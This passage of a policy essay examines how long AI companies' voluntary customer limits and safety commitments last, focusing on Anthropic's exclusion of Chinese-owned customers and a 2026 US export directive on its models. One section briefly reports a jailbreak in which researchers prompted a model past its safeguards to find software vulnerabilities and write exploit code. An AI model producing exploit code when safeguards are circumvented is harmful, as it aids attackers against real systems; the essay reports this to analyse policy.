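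A cloud reseller has little reason to press Anthropic to accept a customer it has rejected, because the reseller can offer that customer one of its own models. But the reseller also has less reason than Anthropic to check customers carefully. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce the ownership rule through cloud resellers when the rule took effect. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's customer checks still vary between sales channels.

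### "A rival will sell anyway"

People who want to drop a limit usually argue that the excluded customer will buy from someone else, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered Claude users a migration kit with 20 million free tokens within hours of Anthropic's September 2025 announcement barring Chinese-owned entities. Alibaba had made a similar offer to OpenAI's customers in 2024. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's absence from China had already spurred the growth of Chinese models.

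But the argument also weakens the case for selling. If Zhipu's model is nearly as good as Claude and much cheaper, Anthropic couldn't charge Chinese customers much or count on keeping them. In the formal model, a good substitute brings D closer to C, which reduces the temptation to cheat. Refusing to sell loses a company the most money when its model is far better than the alternatives, which is also when refusing does the most to keep the capability from the country.

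The strength of this argument depends on who the rival is. An open-weight model may take months to catch up, whereas Microsoft can sell a frontier model today. The argument is therefore much stronger against a limit that only one American developer keeps than against one that all of them keep.

### Principle or commercial strategy?

People who see Anthropic's rule as a matter of principle can point out that the company gave up a noticeable share of its revenue before any competitor did, and kept the rule after learning that competitors were selling. The rule's scope also fits Anthropic's stated fear of compelled cooperation.

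The same facts also fit the commercial reading. The rule kept potential copiers away, cost Anthropic money that its rapid growth soon made up for, and supported its reputation as a trustworthy supplier to American institutions. Anthropic's lobbying for export controls fits this reading too.

Anthropic's attitude to other kinds of restraint gives the commercial reading some support. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company will not slow its development of frontier models alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Yet it did refuse Chinese customers alone. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic would lose its competitive position by slowing down alone, but not by refusing Chinese customers. A principled company could make the same calculation, though, and choose the sacrifices it can survive.

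Lobbying for a law doesn't help to tell the two apart, since both a sincere company and a cynical one would want competitors bound by the same rule. Other evidence would be more useful:

- **The current cost.** An up-to-date estimate of the revenue Anthropic forgoes would show whether it still keeps the rule when the price is in the billions.
- **Large accounts.** Anthropic could publish how long it takes to close an account after linking it to an excluded owner, by size of account. A company acting on principle would close a $50 million account about as fast as a $50 one.
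- **A technical fix for copying.** If Anthropic found a reliable way to make its answers useless for training, the commercial case for the rule would weaken a great deal. The argument about compelled cooperation would be unaffected.
- **Authoritarian customers that don't compete.** Anthropic says it wants AI to serve democratic interests. How it treats a rich autocracy with no AI industry of its own would show how much of the rule is about democracy and how much is about Chinese competitors.

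Most people at Anthropic probably believe in the rule and also think it is good for business. That makes it hard to predict how long the rule will last, because outsiders can't tell which motive the company would act on if the two conflicted.

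## How long have comparable voluntary promises lasted?

In November 2026 Anthropic's ownership rule was only fourteen months old, and no other developer had one. Older promises give a longer record, and the most useful are those in which a supplier gave up business it could legally have taken, though none exactly matches a country limit on AI.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare" when it rewrote the page. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. It probably allowed armies to use the models for paperwork,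 which the old version had banned.

OpenAI did not announce the change. When asked, it first said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, then mentioned national security work it hoped to do. In a fuller statement printed by Verdict, OpenAI said it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop cybersecurity tools, and that it was unclear whether the ban on "military" use allowed this.

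The second reason is more convincing, since a company can make a page readable without deleting those three words. But it justifies only an exception for defensive work, and OpenAI removed the whole ban.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it ever enforced its ban on military use. In 2023 it refused to tell The Intercept whether it would. The ban also had a gap because Microsoft, a major defence contractor, resold OpenAI's software, and OpenAI's limit on China has the same gap.

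### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google kept its pledge for six years and eight months. In June 2018 it confirmed that it would not renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and a few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of principles. Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
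- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google's pledge was narrower than most headlines suggested, because it left room for surveillance that international norms accept. Google also warned that the list "may evolve". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai had not said how Google would be accountable for following the principles.

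In February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles, which had excluded four kinds of use, with three general tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the tenets, still promises to respect international law and human rights and to check that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. Two of the four exclusions therefore remain, but only as things to consider, and those on weapons and surveillance are gone.

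The post says AI has become a general-purpose technology and countries are competing to lead in it. It argues that democracies should win this competition and that companies should help governments that share their values to support national security. It does not mention the deleted list. When AFP asked about the list, a spokesperson only referred to the post, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office objected to the change in a letter to Google and called the new language vague.

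Google and OpenAI both dropped promises that restricted their work for the US military. A company that limits China's access loses foreign customers, but the US government tends to approve. Google's reason for dropping its pledge, that democracies should lead in AI, also supports keeping such a limit. The two cases show that a company can easily drop a promise, but they are poor evidence that it would want to drop a limit on China.

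### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's policy set ability thresholds and matched them to safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called ASL-3. If Anthropic found that a model in training was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, it would "pause training" until that security was in place.

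Under a footnote, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the original policy had reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, in October 2024, which weakened the promise sixteen months before the company dropped it.

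Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix retains the promise to delay in two situations. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the risk isn't contained and no competitor is close, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still lists this appendix.

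Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Williams and Freund report a less flattering justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

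#### Was the promise ever tested?

Anthropic kept its promise on ASL-3 protections, but to a slightly lower standard than it had set before. It activated the protections in May 2025, when it had models that it thought might need them. In the same month, it revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the threats in question did not depend much on such theft.

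Anthropic never had to carry out the pause it had promised for the higher levels, because it rewrote the policy before reaching them. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise that nobody will keep, but worry that other developers will use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Unlike a promise to pause, a country limit costs a company revenue as soon as it takes effect. Anthropic's ownership rule has required it to refuse paying customers since the first day, whereas for 29 months it could keep its promise to pause without ever pausing. A year of keeping the ownership rule is therefore better evidence of commitment than a year of keeping the promise to pause.

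### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Companies can also leave a promise in place and ignore it. Outsiders have more trouble spotting this than a change of wording.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as safety testing, security and watermarking. Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody monitored whether the companies complied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

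They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for each of the 16 companies, and had to support each answer with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

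The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 for the eight that signed two months later.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The second figure must be wrong. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five each satisfied at most two of the three questions, so the average can't exceed 20.8 percent.

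#### What the scores measure

A zero means only that the team found no published proof. A company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with no security, and companies have good reasons to keep some measures secret.

Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on watermarking, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Every company got credit for reporting what its models could do, which companies also do to market them. Wang and colleagues had no comparison with earlier behaviour, so they couldn't show that the commitments had changed anything.

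Their main criticism is that the commitments included no way to monitor companies or tell the public what the companies had done. They also object to vague wording, such as the promise to work on "advancing privacy", which could mean almost anything. A country limit is much more precise, so anyone can check whether it is still in a developer's terms and whom it excludes. But its enforcement is as hard to observe as weight security, and for much the same reason. A provider that explains how it finds excluded users helps them avoid detection.

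At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. Twenty eventually agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below a limit they had set. Publishing a framework was the easier commitment, but eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done it by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

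*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. It gave them low scores and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Facial recognition for US police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three American companies restricted facial recognition within four days. These decisions resemble a country limit more than the other company promises do, because Amazon and Microsoft refused a class of customer while still selling similar technology to others.

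IBM acted first, in 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, including face matching for police. IBM replied that this was not a general-purpose product and that it had kept its promise. The letter's wording gives this reply some support, but many people who read the letter in 2020 would have been surprised by the contract.

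Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, and said it hoped Congress would pass rules in that time. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. Amazon's service terms limit the moratorium to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The project did not necessarily break the moratorium, because Rekognition can also recognise objects, such as weapons.

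Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition technology to US police departments until the country had a national law governing it, grounded in human rights, and that it had no such customers at the time. It later added the ban to the terms of its face recognition service, and in 2024 to the terms of the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. The promise had no fixed end date because Microsoft tied it to a law that Congress has been slow to pass.

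By 2024, four years after banning police from using their facial recognition, neither Amazon nor Microsoft had publicly repealed its ban. But the bans are weak evidence of whether a company would keep a limit that loses it a lot of revenue. Amazon had few known police customers and Microsoft said it had none, whereas a company that limits China's access to its models can lose customers as large as ByteDance. Police departments also rarely hide who they are, so Amazon and Microsoft did not have the problem of banned customers buying through subsidiaries and resellers. And police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC.

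### DNA synthesis companies

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, then mail it to the customers. Because someone might order part of a dangerous virus, several large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen sequences and customers. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

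The members have kept and revised this agreement for well over a decade, although screening costs them money and competitors outside the consortium can skip it. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 required that policy to be revised.

The results of test orders are less reassuring. In 2006, before the consortium existed, the Guardian had a short piece of altered smallpox DNA delivered to a London home. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that 36 of 38 providers had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people.

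The 2024 result shows that a voluntary rule can last for years and still let through most of the orders in a test. The 36 companies did not necessarily break their word. Selling the fragments was legal, some of the companies had never joined the consortium, and some may have judged the customer to be legitimate.

The DNA case resembles enforcing a country limit more than the other cases do, since a provider must decide from limited information whether to accept a customer. But a DNA company can inspect what it is about to ship, and the danger of a sequence does not depend on who orders it. An AI provider enforcing a country limit may find nothing suspicious in a request except who sent it. DNA companies also risk being linked to an epidemic if they are careless, which gives them a stronger motive to screen orders than most AI providers have to refuse a customer such as a hotel chain in Macau.

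### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments set the best-known long-running limits on supplying particular countries. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began to coordinate their rules. Their group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978 and has since grown to 48 governments. The guidelines are not legally binding, but each government applies them through its own export laws.

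In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on its most important condition. A country without recognised nuclear weapon status could buy reactors and fuel only if it put all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India refused to open its weapons facilities, so the rule excluded it.

Members sometimes got around the rule. Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur power station in 2001 and called it a safety measure, though most other members objected. China later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan and argued that they were covered by a deal made before it joined the group in 2004. The group had no power to punish either country, and both remained members.

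On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the full-inspection condition. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States, which had helped found the group in response to India's test, had lobbied hardest for the exemption because it wanted closer ties with India. Several members had reservations, but none blocked the exemption, although any of them could have because the group decides by consensus.

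The rule had mostly kept India out for sixteen years. It remained in force for every other country, and the group could accurately say that it still had its guidelines. A developer could similarly add one valuable market to its list of supported countries and leave the rest of its policy unchanged.

The comparison is weak in two important ways, because the group's members are states, which can imprison exporters for breaking national law, and because a reactor is a large object that takes years to build. The case is more relevant to a limit shared by several suppliers than to one company's decision.

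### The cases compared

In the table, "penalty" means a formal penalty for the company or government that made the promise.

| Promise | Cost to the promiser | Who monitored | Penalty for breach | Duration | How it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban | Possible defence work | OpenAI | None | From 2023 or earlier to January 2024 | Unannounced deletion |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge | Possible defence work | Google | None | June 2018 to February 2025 | General principles replaced it |
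| Anthropic's promise to pause | ASL-3 safeguards; no pause ever came due | Anthropic, with outside review of procedure planned | None | September 2023 to February 2026 | Conditional promises openly replaced it |
| White House commitments | Varied; some cost almost nothing | No official monitor; researchers later | None | Since 2023 | No formal end; average score of 53 percent |
| Seoul commitments | Writing a framework, and possibly withholding a model | No official monitor; researchers later | None | Since May 2024 | Eight of 20 had no framework by November 2025 |
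| IBM on facial recognition | Probably little | Journalists | None | Since June 2020 | British police contract under narrow wording |
| Amazon on facial recognition | Few known customers | Journalists | None | Since June 2020 | Extended from one year to indefinite |
| Microsoft on facial recognition | No current customers, by its account | Journalists | None | Since June 2020 | Written into service terms |
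| DNA screening | Screening costs and lost orders | Companies, with occasional outside tests | No legal penalty | Since 2009 | Revised; most test orders succeeded in 2024 |
| Nuclear supplier guidelines | Lost reactor and fuel sales | Member governments | None under the guidelines | Since 1978 | Exemption for India in 2008 |

The people who made these promises mostly changed them by rewriting the text, and no court or regulator ended any of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rewrote their own policies, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group voted for its exemption. Anyone who wants early warning that a country limit is weakening should therefore compare successive versions of the terms, including the definitions and exceptions. IBM's promise, for example, depended heavily on the words "general purpose".

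The table also shows that promises can last without penalties. None of the promises carried a formal penalty, yet Google's lasted more than six years and the nuclear guidelines have lasted almost half a century. However, the DNA tests show that a long-lasting promise does not necessarily work.

The two oldest entries belong to groups, but two cases can't establish that shared promises outlast solitary ones. Both groups also deal with weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, which may better explain why their promises have lasted. It is also unclear whether promises last longer when companies give up little to keep them. Amazon and Microsoft gave up little and their promises survived, but OpenAI may also have given up little under its military ban before it wanted defence work. What a company gives up to keep a promise can change, so the amount at the start may be a poor guide to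 how long the promise will last.

### The bias in choosing famous cases

Three of the promises are in the table because companies withdrew them, so using them as evidence that AI companies withdraw their promises would be circular. Journalists report when a company drops a pledge, but hardly anyone reports that a pledge is still in place.

Uneven press coverage can make promises seem to fail much more often than they do. Suppose companies make 100 promises and withdraw 10. If the press covers nine of the withdrawals but only five of the 90 promises that survive, a reader who relies on that coverage would put the failure rate at 64 percent (nine of 14) instead of 10 percent.

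Bias can also run the other way, making promises seem to last longer than they do. Companies may drop promises without anyone noticing. OpenAI might have done so if a reporter had not compared two versions of a web page. Scholars study lasting institutions such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and write their histories, while an agreement that collapsed after six months may have left little record.

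Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by scoring every signatory on every commitment, whether or not it had been in the news. A similar study could list every customer limit in AI companies' terms on a fixed date, say 1 January 2024, and use archived copies to see how many survived one, two and three years later. It would need to count narrowed definitions and new exceptions as well as deletions. Otherwise it would record IBM's promise as intact despite the 2008 exemption for India.

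## What changed when the US government ordered limits in 2026?

For eighteen days in June 2026, a US government order barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models. After the government lifted the order, access to Claude from China again depended on Anthropic's own rules. But the Commerce Department had shown that it could cut off foreign users' access to a model overnight. Also in June, OpenAI limited a release because officials asked it to.

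### The voluntary preview

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The order gave several agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use this test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for releasing such models. A developer could give the government access up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Lobbyists reportedly got this period cut from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

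The executive order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models. The department relied on export law, so this did not formally contradict the order, but it gave developers good reason to doubt that the preview would stay voluntary.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

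On Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. By several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than at chips or other hardware (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

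Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A user's location doesn't show their nationality, since many foreigners live in the United States. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses a scheduling app built on Fable 5. The app's requests reach Anthropic under the app maker's key, and nothing in them shows whether the nurse using the app is American or Canadian. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in its guide for customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that internal tools and autonomous agents could also pass foreign employees' requests to a controlled model. Asking every customer to check its staff would have taken more time than Anthropic had that Friday evening.

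The directive and Anthropic's ownership rule excluded different people and companies. US export rules treat a person as foreign if they are neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and a company as foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States. The directive therefore barred a Canadian hospital, which Anthropic's rule allowed. If Northlake, the invented robotics firm from Shenzhen, had a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware and staffed by Americans, the directive would have let that subsidiary use Fable 5, but Anthropic's rule would not have.

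#### A flaw in the safeguards

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration. If so, foreigners could get anything dangerous that this jailbreak exposed from other models, and the directive did not keep it from them. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the government might have worried more about what else the technique could get the model to do than about this exploit.

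To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

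### How access returned

Lutnick partly relaxed the directive on 26 June by removing the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that the exemption covered foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic, but did not address Fable 5.

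On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, in countries Anthropic supports | Selected security partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
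| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public again | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted Fable's protections against anonymous users.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government: earlier access for official testers, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. None of them concerns which countries may buy Claude. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

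### Is answering a prompt an export?

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. One of the rules he cited covers military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter barred Canadians and Danes. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. A group of House members wrote to the department on 18 June that the action raised important questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

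It is also unclear whether using a hosted model involves an export at all. Under US rules, a foreigner inside the country receives a "deemed export" when someone releases controlled technology or source code to them. A Fable user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights or the code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, cites a 2016 Commerce Department statement that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

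The department's best reply may be that distillation, which copies a model from its answers, turns access into a slow release of the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a good argument as long as distillation is similarly laborious, but it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be easy and reliable.

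Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably gave the court less reason to rule on the directive. Developers therefore still don't know whether such an order is lawful, and a company that receives one on a Friday evening has to decide whether to comply before a court can rule.

### OpenAI's limited release

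OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the directive against Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities. At the officials' request, it first released the models to a small group of partners and told the government who those partners were. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default but was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

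OpenAI faced no licence requirement, so its decision was voluntary in the narrow legal sense. But the government had just shut down a competitor's best product for two weeks, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes OpenAI as "forced into a staggered rollout". A company that agrees to a request under those conditions may be accepting a lighter restriction to avoid a heavier one.

OpenAI also gave its own safety reason, saying it combined stronger safeguards with a phased release because the models' abilities had jumped and it was uncertain how people might use them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay OpenAI would have chosen anyway, so the GPT-5.6 release shouldn't be counted as evidence that companies keep limits they are free to drop.

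Mythos 5 raises the same difficulty in reverse, because its limit began as an order and continued, at least for a while, as something closer to a request. The legal order ended on 30 June, and Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply its partners. But it said that day that it was still coordinating with the government to give more partners access, including foreign ones.

Neither company was making a decision specifically about China. OpenAI's preview excluded a bank in Frankfurt as well as a laboratory in Beijing, and OpenAI complained that this kept the models from "global partners who need them".

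### What allies lost

The partial approval of 26 June did not restore access for foreign organisations, because every organisation on the approved list was American. A French engineer at an approved US company could use Mythos 5 again, but a French company defending its own network could not.

According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later. The EU may not have started using Mythos by then, since on 1 July European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was still hoping to gain access through Anthropic's Glasswing programme. He said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

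The directive also covered foreign safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Three days after the launch, the United States barred foreign nationals, including the institute's British staff, from using the model. Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from national institutes, meeting in Seoul in July, asked to get relevant US government information earlier if Washington planned similar action.

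It is easier to show that the order annoyed allies than that it caused them practical harm. They had had access to the two models for three days at most, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. That should have included Mythos Preview, which its security partners had been using since April. Nobody has pointed to an attack that succeeded because a foreign defender lacked Mythos 5 in June. But allies could rely less on American models after the order, because a hospital or power company can't build its defences around a tool that might suddenly become unavailable.

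#### The "trusted partners" idea

Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France that month and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. European leaders also met Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting was inconclusive.

A government on such a list would have some protection from the next directive. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the standards instead of having them imposed on them. Chatham House warns that a scheme for only some countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with access and those without.

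Singapore made its own agreement with Anthropic in October 2026, covering technical exchanges on evaluating models, standards for testing them and responding to incidents. The agreement does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Singaporean organisations can apply to use Anthropic's latest released models to test their own security, whereas the United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before release.

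This is a modest deal for a country where Anthropic had just opened an office. It also offers little protection against another directive, because a contract with Anthropic can't override a US government order.

### Should governments decide?

A law that barred Chinese-owned customers from frontier models would bind every developer, so ByteDance couldn't buy access from Microsoft when Anthropic refuses to sell it. Developers that broke the law could face prosecution. Officials may also know things a developer can't find out, such as whether a harmless-looking company in Dubai is buying for a foreign intelligence service.

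Anthropic objected to the directive but accepts part of this case, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. RUSI also sees reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access. It contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. The US executive order relies on a classified threshold, so a developer in London can't know what would trigger it.

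The June directive had few of the advantages a law could offer. It applied to one developer and not to its competitors. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to. Officials may still have had good intelligence, but without that review, it is harder to argue that the directive drew on everything the government knew.

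Chatham House objects mainly to how often the policy changed. Within a month, the government announced a voluntary system, imposed a ban, made an exception for American organisations and then lifted the ban. Chatham House argues that these changes confuse markets and put off investors. It adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one, and that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis caused by AI.

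RUSI worries more about the effect on the companies. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate its terms with the government alone, and some have very little leverage. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done that to an American company, and the two were still fighting over it in court. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the directive suggests that officials had a wider concern about cyber abilities, even though the dispute could make the directive look like retaliation. It doesn't explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic a threat of prosecution.

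A statute with published thresholds would resolve most of these objections, because they are about how the government acted. But even a clear, stable law would shut out foreign testers such as the British institute if it barred all foreign nationals, so it would need an exception for allied governments.

RUSI also expects the cut-off to encourage other countries to build their own models. It cites a new EU package on technological sovereignty and a British coalition, including the defence company BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Work on both must have begun before 12 June, so they reflect an existing wish for independence rather than a reaction to the directive.

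### The November rules cover chips

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued its most important later rule on China's access to American AI technology. It covers chips and rented computing power, not access to models. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

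So if Northlake's Singapore office wanted to rent thousands of advanced chips in Malaysia to train its own model, the chips' supplier would need a licence. But the new rule wouldn't stop the office from sending prompts to one of OpenAI's models.

The November rule also removed a control on exporting model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 but the Trump administration had never enforced. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that the government might follow its letters with a published control on models above some technical threshold. The rule instead loosened controls on weights and did not change those on access to hosted models.

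Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need US licences for the most advanced chips, because Washington considers these countries likely places for chips to be illegally diverted to China. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, promised to help legitimate businesses keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore was again negotiating access to American AI, this time hardware, a month after its agreement with Anthropic.

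Politics may affect how firmly the government applies the rule. The department issued it the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. According to the news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings.

### Do orders strengthen company limits or replace them?

A company might keep a limit on China if it feared that dropping the limit would provoke a government order, but the government's action in June gave developers little reason to fear that. The government acted against Anthropic over a flaw in its safeguards, not over a sale to an excluded customer. A developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment would work on preventing jailbreaks and show officials its models early, and it could do both without checking who owns its customers.

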